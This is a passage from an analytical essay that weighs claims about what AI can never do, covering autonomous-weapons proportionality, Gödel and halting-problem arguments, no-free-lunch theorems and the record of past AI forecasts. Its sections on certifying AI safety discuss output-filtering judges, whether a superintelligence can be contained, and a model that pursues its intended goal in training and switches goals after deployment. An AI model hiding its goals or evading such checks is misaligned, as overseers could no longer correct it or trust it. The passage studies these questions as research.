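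The philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" is a famous argument of this type. Searle imagined himself in a room, following written instructions that let him answer in Chinese as well as a person would, although he understood no Chinese. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, he set no limit on how well a machine could perform. They still found predictions in the intuitions around the argument, and a reader can try the same with (c). Often the intuition is that a machine without understanding will eventually make a terrible mistake in a case unlike any it has handled before. Anyone who believes this is claiming (b) and should defend it with evidence about mistakes.

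Version (c) may well be true, but to support a ban it needs the further premise that how an attacker reached a decision matters legally or morally. The legal sources that Human Rights Watch quoted in 2012 partly support both sides. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties, which concerns the attack more than the attacker's mind. The Red Cross's commentary calls proportionality above all "a question of common sense and good faith" for commanders, and it is hard to see what good faith would be in a machine. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the study of experts and officers, suggests understanding the principle through virtue ethics, the tradition that puts a person's character at the centre of morality. On that view (c) could matter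 a great deal, but the dispute would be about whether using a machine without human understanding is acceptable, rather than about what AI will be able to do.

### Changing the claim in the middle of the argument

People often move from one version of the claim to another when challenged, sometimes without noticing. In its 2012 discussion of proportionality, Human Rights Watch begins with the number of possible scenarios, which is version (b), and goes on to the psychology of human judgment, which is version (c). It then considers the reply that a future AI might reason well enough. Its answer, that the robot would still lack the understanding and mercy needed for wise choices "beyond the proportionality test", is no longer about proportionality.

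"Even if" arguments are fine as long as each has its own evidence and its own conclusion. In 2014, Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* argued that inanimate machines could not "truly comprehend" the value of a life. It argued separately that, even if engineers might one day overcome the technical problems, failing to ban the weapons now could put earlier models into service. A reader can assess each argument on its own. It is a mistake, however, to give up (a) and (b), fall back on (c), and still claim that the weapons will kill more civilians, because (c) does not imply any additional deaths.

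Supporters of military AI can make the same mistake in reverse when they cite a high score on legal questions as proof that a machine can judge real attacks. Shoker and Dorsey describe a similar case, in which the US Department of Defense reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. They reply that saving time is not the same as being accurate or protecting civilians. It is worth asking people on either side in advance what result would change their minds.

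Another common error is to conclude that a machine cannot learn a task because nobody can write down the rules for it. Nobody has written down satisfactory rules for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, but programs learned to do it from labelled examples. Human Rights Watch may be right that value judgments about a strike "cannot be boiled down to a simple algorithm", as it wrote in 2012, but that doesn't show that a machine cannot learn to make them. By 2025 it had changed its wording to "pre-programmed or trained" and argued that the training data limit what a system can do, which is a reason that does apply to learning.

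This is the better objection for proportionality. A program that learns from examples needs someone to supply the right answers, and experts do not agree on them. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* presents two models that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. One counts only physical damage as collateral damage, and the other also counts psychological damage. Neither can learn which definition is correct, because the designers have to decide what counts as harm before training starts.

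Training on human verdicts would not avoid the problem. Statman and colleagues' study found differences between American and Israeli officers' answers, so a program trained on the American answers would probably permit some strikes that one trained on the Israeli answers would reject. Judging proportionality might then be what Raji and colleagues call practically impossible, but only for developers who have no agreed set of cases. An army that recorded its commanders' decisions and what they knew at the time could train a program to imitate them, including their habitual mistakes.

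## Weighing mathematical proofs of impossibility

Some claims that something will never happen are beyond dispute. Nobody will ever write the square root of two as a fraction of whole numbers, even with a faster computer, because no such fraction exists. An equally rigorous proof that AI can never do X would establish the first premise of the argument for a ban.

Many theorems about AI have the form "every method fails on some case". An argument for a ban usually needs the much stronger claim that every method fails on the particular case that matters. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because different methods may fail on different cases, and some method may succeed on the one that matters.

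### Lucas's argument from Gödel

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out to prove that no machine can be a complete model of a human mind. He relied on Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that contains simple arithmetic, a formula that amounts to "this system cannot prove this formula". If the system proved the formula, it would contradict itself, so a consistent system cannot prove it. The formula is therefore true, because that is all it asserts.

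Lucas then argues as follows:

1. A machine applies definite rules to definite starting assumptions, so everything it can prove about arithmetic is a theorem of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel formula, which the machine cannot prove.
3. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the formula is true.
4. The human can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the same goes for any other machine.

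Giving the machine the missing formula as an extra axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel formula of its own.

Many critics attack step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that the formula is true only if the system is consistent, so a person must know that the machine is consistent before drawing Lucas's conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* collects several objections. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a system rich enough to match a mind might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel formula. Hilary Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem would not apply. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", since people drop a contradiction when they notice it. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently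 assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

Step 1 contains the hidden assumption that Armstrong and colleagues identified. The formal system in Gödel's theorem is logically omniscient: it counts as proving everything that follows from its axioms, however long the proof. No real program or person does this. A program that does mathematics may guess, make mistakes and correct itself even though its chip follows its rules perfectly, so the statements it asserts need not be the theorems of any consistent system. Lucas held that the theorem would still apply to a fallible machine that corrected itself, but then it is hard to see why it would not also apply to a fallible person who does the same. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel's result to language models, grants that human reasoning has the same limit if one models it as a finite system.

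Even if Lucas is right, his conclusion does little to support a ban. He allows that a machine might be better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he admits that the question it fails on is rather trivial. A weapon does not need to prove its own Gödel formula to tell a soldier from a civilian. He also considers a machine so complex that it gets the Gödel question right, and replies that it would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act" but a mind its builders had created. His argument therefore leaves open the possibility that engineers could build such a system, and a treaty would have to cover it whether or not it counted as a machine.

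### No free lunch

Edmonds's proof that no intelligence can be best at everything builds on theorems that David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Those theorems assume that every possible problem is equally likely, as the survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) states.

A small example shows the effect of this assumption. A program sees the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 and has to guess whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If every sequence is equally likely, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 is as common as 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, so a program that expects the pattern to continue is right half the time, and so is one that expects it to break. Averaged over all possible sequences, every strategy does only as well as random guessing.

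In a world without regularities, experience would be worthless to people as well. The actual world has them, so a learner that expects the right ones will beat a learner that doesn't. As Brcic and Yampolskiy put it, there are free lunches once a problem has more structure. The tasks that people do are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible tasks, so Edmonds's proof does not rule out a program that beats people at all the tasks they do. Such a program would have to do badly on other problems, but these could be problems that no human ever meets.

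The theorems give some support to Human Rights Watch's worry about unanticipated situations on the battlefield, because no learner can be reliable in conditions unrelated to anything it has learned from. But the same is true of a soldier, and we can't use the theorems to predict how closely the next war will resemble the training data.

### Why no test can certify every program

The argument from the halting problem is more serious because it concerns safety directly. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains it with a gatekeeper who reads programs and decides which may run. One rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. The gatekeeper wants a checker that correctly determines, for any program, whether it will ever break this rule.

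If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program P finishes on any given input. We would write a new program that runs P on that input in a sealed simulation and opens the safe if P finishes. The new program is unsafe exactly when P finishes, so checking its safety would also determine whether P finishes or runs forever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether a given program halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. If such a program D existed, a programmer could write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. If D reports that it halts, G loops forever, and if D reports that it does not, G stops at once. When G is given its own code, D's report about G is therefore wrong either way. So D cannot exist, and neither can the safety checker, since it would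 do D's job.

The same argument works for behaviours other than opening the safe. Henry Rice showed in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, as long as the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the proof, which uses the same trick, except that the new program goes on to behave like some program that has the property instead of opening the safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to whether an AI's outputs will always satisfy a given standard. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar argument in 2021 to conclude that superintelligence "cannot be contained", meaning that nobody can always recognise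 a harmful program before it acts.

A checker can fail on short programs. One of Pérez-Acle's programs searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The safe stays shut if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote. Watching the program run would eventually show that it opens the safe, if it does, but could never show that it doesn't, because the next number might be the exception.

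### From "not every program" to "no program"

Turing and Rice proved that no single test gives the right answer for all programs. People can still show that particular programs are safe. A program that prints the date and stops will never open the safe, and anyone can verify this by reading it. Melo and colleagues call "arbitrary" the key word in the theorem. There are infinitely many programs that engineers can prove to be safe, and they can produce more by combining parts with known properties in ways that preserve those properties.

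In Melo and colleagues' simplest design, a second program, which they call a judge, checks each of an AI's outputs before it leaves the system and replaces any that breaks the standard with a harmless one. As long as both programs always finish, the design guarantees that the combined system meets the standard, whatever the AI was trying to do.

Pérez-Acle makes a similar point about his gatekeeper, who doesn't need a verdict on every program. If the gatekeeper refuses whatever it cannot certify, no unsafe program gets through, but it will also turn away some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound rulebook leaves out a safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. A time limit also helps, since it is possible to determine whether a program will open the safe in the next hour, although in the worst case this takes about as long as running the program. In simulations with 2.2 million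 random programs, he found that the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that the programs that defeat a checker are mainly those that somebody designed to do so.

A pessimist can reply that the powerful systems people build may not be among the provable ones. A neural network's internal numbers, often billions of them, are set by training rather than written by a programmer, so the network has no parts with known properties for a proof to start from. A single pass through an ordinary network always finishes, so a tester could in principle try every possible input, but an input of 300 bits, about forty characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent also runs its network in a loop and may decide when to stop, so it isn't guaranteed to finish unless its designers impose a limit. The filter also depends on a judge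 that someone has to write. Melo and colleagues describe this as the main practical difficulty, and nobody knows how to do it for a standard like "does not harm people".

It is also little comfort that the hard cases are adversarial, because a superintelligence trying to pass an inspection would be among the most capable adversaries. Melo and colleagues discuss the possibility that a large model will pursue the intended goal during training and switch to a different one after deployment.

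This is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises to certify a superintelligence. But it is a judgment about how engineers build AI at present, and it does not follow from the halting problem. Making it a theorem would require a proof that no sufficiently capable system can be proved safe, and neither Turing nor Rice proved anything about capability. Without that proof, it supports a rule against running systems that nobody can show to be safe, but not the stronger claim that nobody will ever be able to show it.

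### The survey of impossibility results

Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than forty results that bear on AI and sort them by the mechanism that makes something impossible:

- Deduction: proof cannot reach every truth. Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's theorems belong here.
- Indistinguishability: different causes produce the same data, so no quantity of data can tell them apart. For example, behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants, because someone with other wants and a different way of planning could act identically.
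- Induction: a finite amount of experience fits many different generalisations. This is where they put the no-free-lunch theorems.
- Trade-offs: several desirable things cannot all be had at once, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems.
- Intractability: a solution exists, but finding it would take more time or memory than anyone has.

Critics of emotion recognition who say that a face contains too little information are making an indistinguishability claim. If fear and surprise produced exactly the same face, no software could tell them apart from the face alone. The mathematics is easy, but psychologists would have to do the hard work of showing that the faces really are the same.

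The survey also records how solid each result is. The list includes conjectures and rough sketches as well as proofs, and Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that some of the theorems are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. One result is that no explanation of an AI's decisions can be both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. It treats an explanation as a mathematical proof, which few people expect when they ask a doctor or a bank to explain a decision. Another is that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the actions of a superhuman AI. This result depends on an unstated definition of such an AI, and it does not rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough.

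Overall, they conclude that probabilistic guarantees of safety are attainable but 100% guarantees are not, both because deduction has limits and because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world.

### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

Yampolskiy himself goes further, arguing that people cannot both benefit from an intelligence greater than their own and stay safely in charge of it. His proof appears in the survey with the remark that it works only "under degenerate conditions".

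He distinguishes four kinds of control. Under explicit control, a machine carries out orders literally. Under implicit control, it interprets them with common sense. Under aligned control, it also tries to work out what the person intended. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what would be best for the person in the long run. The proof covers only explicit control, and it relies on self-referential paradoxes such as "Disobey this order," which a machine can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction.

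A human soldier could not obey that order either. Brcic and Yampolskiy say that the proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent under explicit control, including a human, and even to a person's attempts at self-control. They take this as a sign that the notion of explicit control needs more work, and they call for research on the other three kinds of control. This concession is notable because one of them proposed the thesis. People supervise employees, and governments mostly control their armies, without the kind of control that the proof rules out.

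Yampolskiy's wider case does not depend on the paradox. Anyone trying to control a superintelligence would want to predict it, understand its explanations, verify its code, contain it and switch it off, and the survey has an entry against each of these. Most of the entries rule out only a perfect version of the tool, and several imperfect tools might together keep the risk low. Researchers have found that switching an AI off is possible under some assumptions and impossible under others, so the survey's entry on this is not a settled impossibility.

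They might also fail together, and then the comparison with employees and armies no longer holds, because an employer who misjudges an employee can usually dismiss the employee and repair the damage. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophe as a state from which there is no return, and they agree with Yampolskiy's earlier paper that people need an option to "undo". If a superintelligence could take that option away, a failure rate that would be excellent for an aircraft might be far too high. This is the strongest part of the case for uncontrollability, but it concerns how much risk to accept, and the theorems do not estimate that risk. Brcic and Yampolskiy ask, "But, how much is enough?" and leave the question open. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence does not depend on proof being required, since scientists could reach a consensus on safety from weaker evidence.

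### Claims that human-level AI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that nobody will ever build a machine with human-level intelligence, restating the case they made in a 2022 book. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, and Landgrebe and Smith claim that no mathematics can adequately model that system. They conclude that no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

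The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic when the average over one long history is the same as the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example of a gamble that is not ergodic. In each round, a player's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40%, with equal chances. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with 100 dollars and has one win and one loss is left with 90, and almost everyone who keeps playing eventually loses nearly all their money.

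Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is non-ergodic in a far more complicated way, so past data never properly represent the future. The guarantees of machine learning depend on a system meeting the same kind of data in use as in training. If the data change, they write, good results in training provide "no guarantee" about later performance. That is correct, but it doesn't prove that the system will fail. Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they regard the brain as purely physical, so at least one kind of physical system can do it.

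Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on a well-known programming benchmark after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. The leaked solutions would have inflated scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which would have lowered them. Landgrebe and Smith caution against concluding that the benchmark evidence vindicates their thesis.

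William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches, replied to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He separates two meanings of "cannot". The "Epistemic Cannot" means that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot" means that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version and cite the halting problem as an example of what they mean. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book, only phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model" and an appeal to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not happen. He suggests that physicists before Newton could have said the same about calculus.

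He also doubts that AI needs a perfect model of the brain. A machine only has to perform within the range of human ability, and people get by with partial and often mistaken models of the world. The 2026 essay does not answer this objection. Landgrebe and Smith still say that they "do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics required, which is a prediction about what mathematicians can do.

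Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) do offer a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human-level AI is possible in principle but claim that creating it by learning from data is intractable. Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has flawless samples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia succeeds if the method has a reasonable probability of finding a program that picks a human-like behaviour somewhat more often than chance would.

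Suppose that Ingenia had an efficient method for this. Van Rooij and colleagues show that Ingenia could then use it to solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which asks whether a small program can predict some given data perfectly or no small program can do noticeably better than guessing. The data is promised to fit one of these two cases. Ingenia could run the method on the data, test the resulting program on fresh samples, and answer "perfect" if the program beat chance. But Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Ingenia's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys".

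Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. Ingenia's method only has to work on data about human behaviour, whereas Perfect-vs-Chance may involve any data that a computer can efficiently generate. A method that learns human behaviour well might be useless on those data, and Ingenia could not then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy adds that if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, the same reasoning would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which programs already do. It would also show that no program can feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

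Every learning method fails on some data, but van Rooij and colleagues did not show that human behaviour is an example. To repair their proof, they would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, and they would have to account for the built-in expectations of particular learning methods, such as networks whose design suits natural images. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that this proof does not rule out human-level AI, not that such AI is feasible. Even a repaired proof would be about imitating people, and a machine can surpass people at a task without imitating them, as chess programs do.

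If these claims are right and human-level AI is impossible, so is superintelligence. A ban on developing it would then prevent nothing, and it might get in the way of useful related research. A campaigner for the ban therefore cannot use the thesis of Landgrebe and Smith, whose book is subtitled "AI without fear", to support it, and has to hope that they are wrong or at least admit that they might be. Someone who thinks they are probably right could still want the ban as insurance in case they are wrong.

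In the weapons debate, the same thesis supports a ban instead, because a machine that can never match human judgment might never judge proportionality as a commander does. But the thesis would not be enough to justify banning all autonomous weapons, since Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers can do many narrower tasks, and shooting down a missile over the open sea may be one of them.

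## Checking the record of earlier impossibility claims

People who doubt a claim about what AI will never do often list earlier claims that turned out to be wrong. "Machines will never do X" is proved false when a machine does X, but the passage of time can't prove it true, because a machine might still do X later. A list of settled claims would therefore contain only failures, even if most claims of this kind were correct.

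Predictions that AI will *eventually* do X have the opposite problem. They can be proven right but never wrong, because AI might still do X later, so all the settled ones are correct. Only a prediction with a deadline can be proven either right or wrong.

### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

The most familiar examples come from outside AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, we should be sceptical of the technology but not "bet our lives against it", because such scientists' track record is too poor. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called harnessing atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, and Leo Szilard is said to have thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and was running one within four years. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that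 people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, found these stories less clear than they sound, largely by reading Ord's own footnotes. Rutherford's remark irritated Szilard into looking for a method, so the prediction helped cause its own failure. Rutherford may also have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent, and events with a ten percent chance do sometimes happen. The evidence for Wright's prediction is a speech he gave in 1908, after he had succeeded.

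Aird's more general objection is that anyone who looks for a handful of embarrassing forecasts will find them, whether experts are wrong 99% of the time or 1% of the time. One reader of *Failures in technology forecasting* replied that a misleading forecast does about as much harm as a false one, whatever percentage the expert had in mind. Another pointed out that even hand-picked cases set a minimum. If aircraft and nuclear weapons are among the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of those technologies took nearly everyone by surprise.

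That is correct, but a minimum of 2% is consistent with experts who are almost always right. The stories prove that a leading scientist can be badly wrong about a technology, but they give very little evidence of how often this happens. Ord mainly needs to show that it can happen, since he is writing about risks to human survival. Both sides in arguments about bans can also use the stories. A campaigner against superintelligence can cite Rutherford against people who say nobody will ever build it, and a defender of autonomous weapons can cite him against Human Rights Watch.

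### Counting claim-years

It is fairer to measure how long claims last. Some claims have not yet been refuted, just as some patients are still alive when a medical study ends. Medical researchers account for those patients by counting the time they observed each patient as well as the deaths. By the same method, an impossibility claim made in 1980 and refuted in 2000 adds one refutation and 20 claim-years, while a claim made in 2006 and still unrefuted in 2026 adds 20 claim-years but no refutation. Dividing total refutations by total claim-years gives a yearly failure rate.

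As an invented example, suppose someone collects 20 claims and follows them for an average of 20 years each, or 400 claim-years in total. Eight of the claims fail and twelve still stand, so the failure rate is 8/400, or 2% a year. At that rate, a claim has a 0.98^20, or about 67%, chance of lasting another 20 years, and about a 33% chance of failing in that time. A list of only the settled claims from this collection would show eight failures out of eight.

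Eight refutations are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the sample were perfectly fair, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9% to 3.9% a year, which means a 16% to 55% chance that a claim is refuted within 20 years.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but there are reasons to expect it to change. The easiest claims to refute tend to fail early, so those that have lasted for decades are probably harder to refute than average. But far more people and money go into AI now than in 1970, so a claim now faces more attempts to refute it each year.

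Someone impartial has to decide when a claim has failed. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999. The volunteers judged them true or weakly true 42% of the time. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct. People who claimed that AI would never do something have the same reason to judge their own claims generously.

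### What people actually claimed

Popular lists often get the claims wrong. Many include Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of searching documents by machine, who wrote in 1960 that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". He thought that playing chess includes seeing the board, for example seeing that the line between two pieces is empty. He accepted that a computer could work this out by calculation, and he did not deny that it could choose good moves. His definition is strange, since blind people play chess, but computers could beat every human champion, as they since have, without refuting what he meant.

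Other quotations are hard to trace. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer's remark about a ten-seat airliner, "There will never be a bigger plane built", without giving a source. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a speaker as saying that the threat of AI putting all of humanity out of work "will never happen", but the quoted sentence has words missing and others added in brackets, so readers can't tell exactly what the speaker ruled out.

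Paraphrase can also make a claim stronger or broader. In 1954 Time's *Science* reported, in its own words, that the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given up all hope that a machine could acceptably translate real literature. He was more hopeful about technical prose. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called it unreasonable to aim at translation that was both fully automatic and of high quality, but he expected people and machines together to produce good commercial translation in the near future. An appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), gives his argument against full automation. Its best-known example is the word "pen" in a story about a child's toy box, where it means a playpen. He held that no program could work this out, because it would need to know the usual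 sizes of pens and boxes.

Recent claims are easier to check because the papers are online. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) wrote that they "reject the very idea" of a machine that could emulate human conversation. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language, such as written text with nothing to connect it to the world, cannot learn what the words mean.

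The table below lists sixteen claims. Most are famous, and people tend to remember a claim because it failed or started a quarrel, so the table is not a random sample. Quotation marks show the claimant's own words. The quotations from Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, come from Landgrebe and Smith, and the quotations from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus come from Armstrong and colleagues.

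| Year | Who | Claim | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | Lovelace | Babbage's engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" | Disputed, if extended to modern computers |
| 1936 | Turing | No program can tell, for every program, whether it halts | Stands as a theorem |
| 1954 | Bar-Hillel, as paraphrased by Time | No machine will acceptably translate real literature | Disputed |
| 1960 | Bar-Hillel | "Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation" | Largely false for everyday text |
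| 1960 | Taube | Machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football" | Unrefuted in the sense he meant |
| 1961 | Lucas | No machine can be a complete model of a human mind | Disputed |
| 1965 | Dreyfus | "The boundary may be near" for what computers can do | False |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert | An early type of neural network can solve only a very limited range of problems | Stands, but not for later networks |
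| 1980 | Searle | Running a program is never enough for understanding | Disputed |
| 2012 | Deutsch, as paraphrased by Armstrong and colleagues | Nobody can build human-level AI without a new understanding of knowledge | Disputed |
| 2012 | Human Rights Watch | Obeying the law of war takes "human qualities that they inherently lack" | Unrefuted, but softened in 2016 |
| 2019 | Landgrebe and Smith | A machine that emulates human conversation: "we reject the very idea" | False for short chats, otherwise disputed |
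| 2020 | Bender and Koller | A system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning" | Disputed |
| 2021 | Alfonseca and colleagues | A superintelligence "cannot be contained" | Untested |
| 2024 | Van Rooij and colleagues | Learning from data cannot feasibly produce human-level AI | Unrefuted, but the proof has a gap |
| 2026 | Landgrebe and Smith | Machines "will not be able to cope" with sequences absent from their training data | Too recent to judge |

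Only three of the sixteen claims have clearly or largely failed, and one of those failed only for short conversations. This record is much better than a list of famous blunders would suggest, but much of the difference comes from claims that no machine's performance could refute.

### Different kinds of claim fail at different rates

A correct theorem stays true, but people can be wrong about what it covers. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the perceptron, an early neural network, could solve only a very limited range of problems. Their mathematics still holds, but anyone who applied it to neural networks in general was wrong. Networks with more layers escape those limits, and they are behind most of the AI advances since about 2010.

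A conceptual claim can last indefinitely if nothing a machine does could count against it, so how long it has lasted is no evidence that it is true. Searle's Chinese room argument, for example, has lasted 46 years, but nothing a machine did in that time could have counted against it.

Mixing these claims with the others distorts the rate. Suppose we add Turing's theorem and the arguments of Lucas and Searle to the invented sample. They contribute 201 claim-years and no refutations. The rate drops from 2% to 1.3% a year, and the chance of failure within 20 years drops from 33% to about 24%, although we have learned nothing new about, say, translation. The calculation is useful only if the sample contains claims of the same kind as the one in question.

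Claims that the data lack the necessary information should fall somewhere in between. They fail if somebody finds an overlooked signal or a new source of data, but there may be none to find. Claims that extrapolate from the weaknesses of current systems should fail fastest, because engineers are working on those weaknesses.

The 2019 claim about conversation belongs partly to each kind. Landgrebe and Smith named three "insurmountable hurdles": dialogue did not fit any known type of mathematical model, nobody could ever collect enough examples to train a machine, and what people say does not fully reveal what they mean. They also pointed out that nothing built since the 1960s, up to Siri and Alexa, had come close.

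Less than six years later, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people talk with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, about as often as the real person, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

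Landgrebe and Smith can reply that five minutes is not the whole of human conversation, and that even in 2019 they did not consider Turing's version of the test a useful criterion for general intelligence. Their claim was about dialogue "in its full generality". But they also said that a machine would have to discuss an open-ended variety of subjects without the human having to make special efforts because it is a machine. Chatbots now come close enough to this that the burden is on them to say what is still missing. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith still list dialogue among the human capacities that no program can reproduce.

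### The optimists' record

The optimists did no better. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects their predictions. In 1958 the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year.

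Mitchell attributes some of this to a mistake about which tasks are hard. People find chess difficult and walking down a crowded pavement easy, so when a computer learned to play chess, they assumed that computers would soon manage the pavement too. But the tasks people find easy were often the harder ones for machines.

All these predictions had deadlines, so we can tell that they failed. But a prediction can miss its deadline and still be right about what is possible. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 machines would fool people about 30% of the time in his test. If we take Jones and Bergen's experiment as the first clear success, he was about 25 years too early. Someone who said in 2000 that no machine would ever do it would also have been wrong.

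Mitchell's own descriptions of AI's limits are a good model of how to word a claim. She wrote in 2021 that the skills needed for charades were "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today". If a machine played charades well in 2026, that sentence would be out of date but still true of 2021.

### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

Armstrong and colleagues compared two cases in which judging predictions by who made them would have worked badly.

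In 1955 four researchers, including Minsky and Shannon, proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College for ten people. They thought that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions or improve themselves. The proposal was careful and divided the subject sensibly, and its writers knew as much about computers as anyone alive. Yet a leading computer of the time had only about nine kilobytes of memory. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that few predictions this plausible have been so wrong.

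Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, compared AI with alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), he saw in the field a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He correctly predicted that the optimism of his day would fade and that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language, with context, and with the unconscious processes by which people recognise objects. Armstrong and colleagues find that he was often right for the right reasons.

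Dreyfus also wrote in his 1965 paper that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about machines that were not digital. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess and had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which depends heavily on ambiguous language. Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible, but the paper reads as though progress had a limit.

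Dreyfus had good evidence that certain problems were hard but much weaker evidence that nobody would find a way around them, and researchers eventually did. Similarly, a reader can accept Human Rights Watch's argument that reading a civilian's intentions is a difficult problem without accepting that machines will never solve it.

### How well do experts forecast AI?

Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. AI forecasting meets neither condition, and someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years has to wait thirty years to find out whether they were right.

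*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and more than a third fell about 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They also found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

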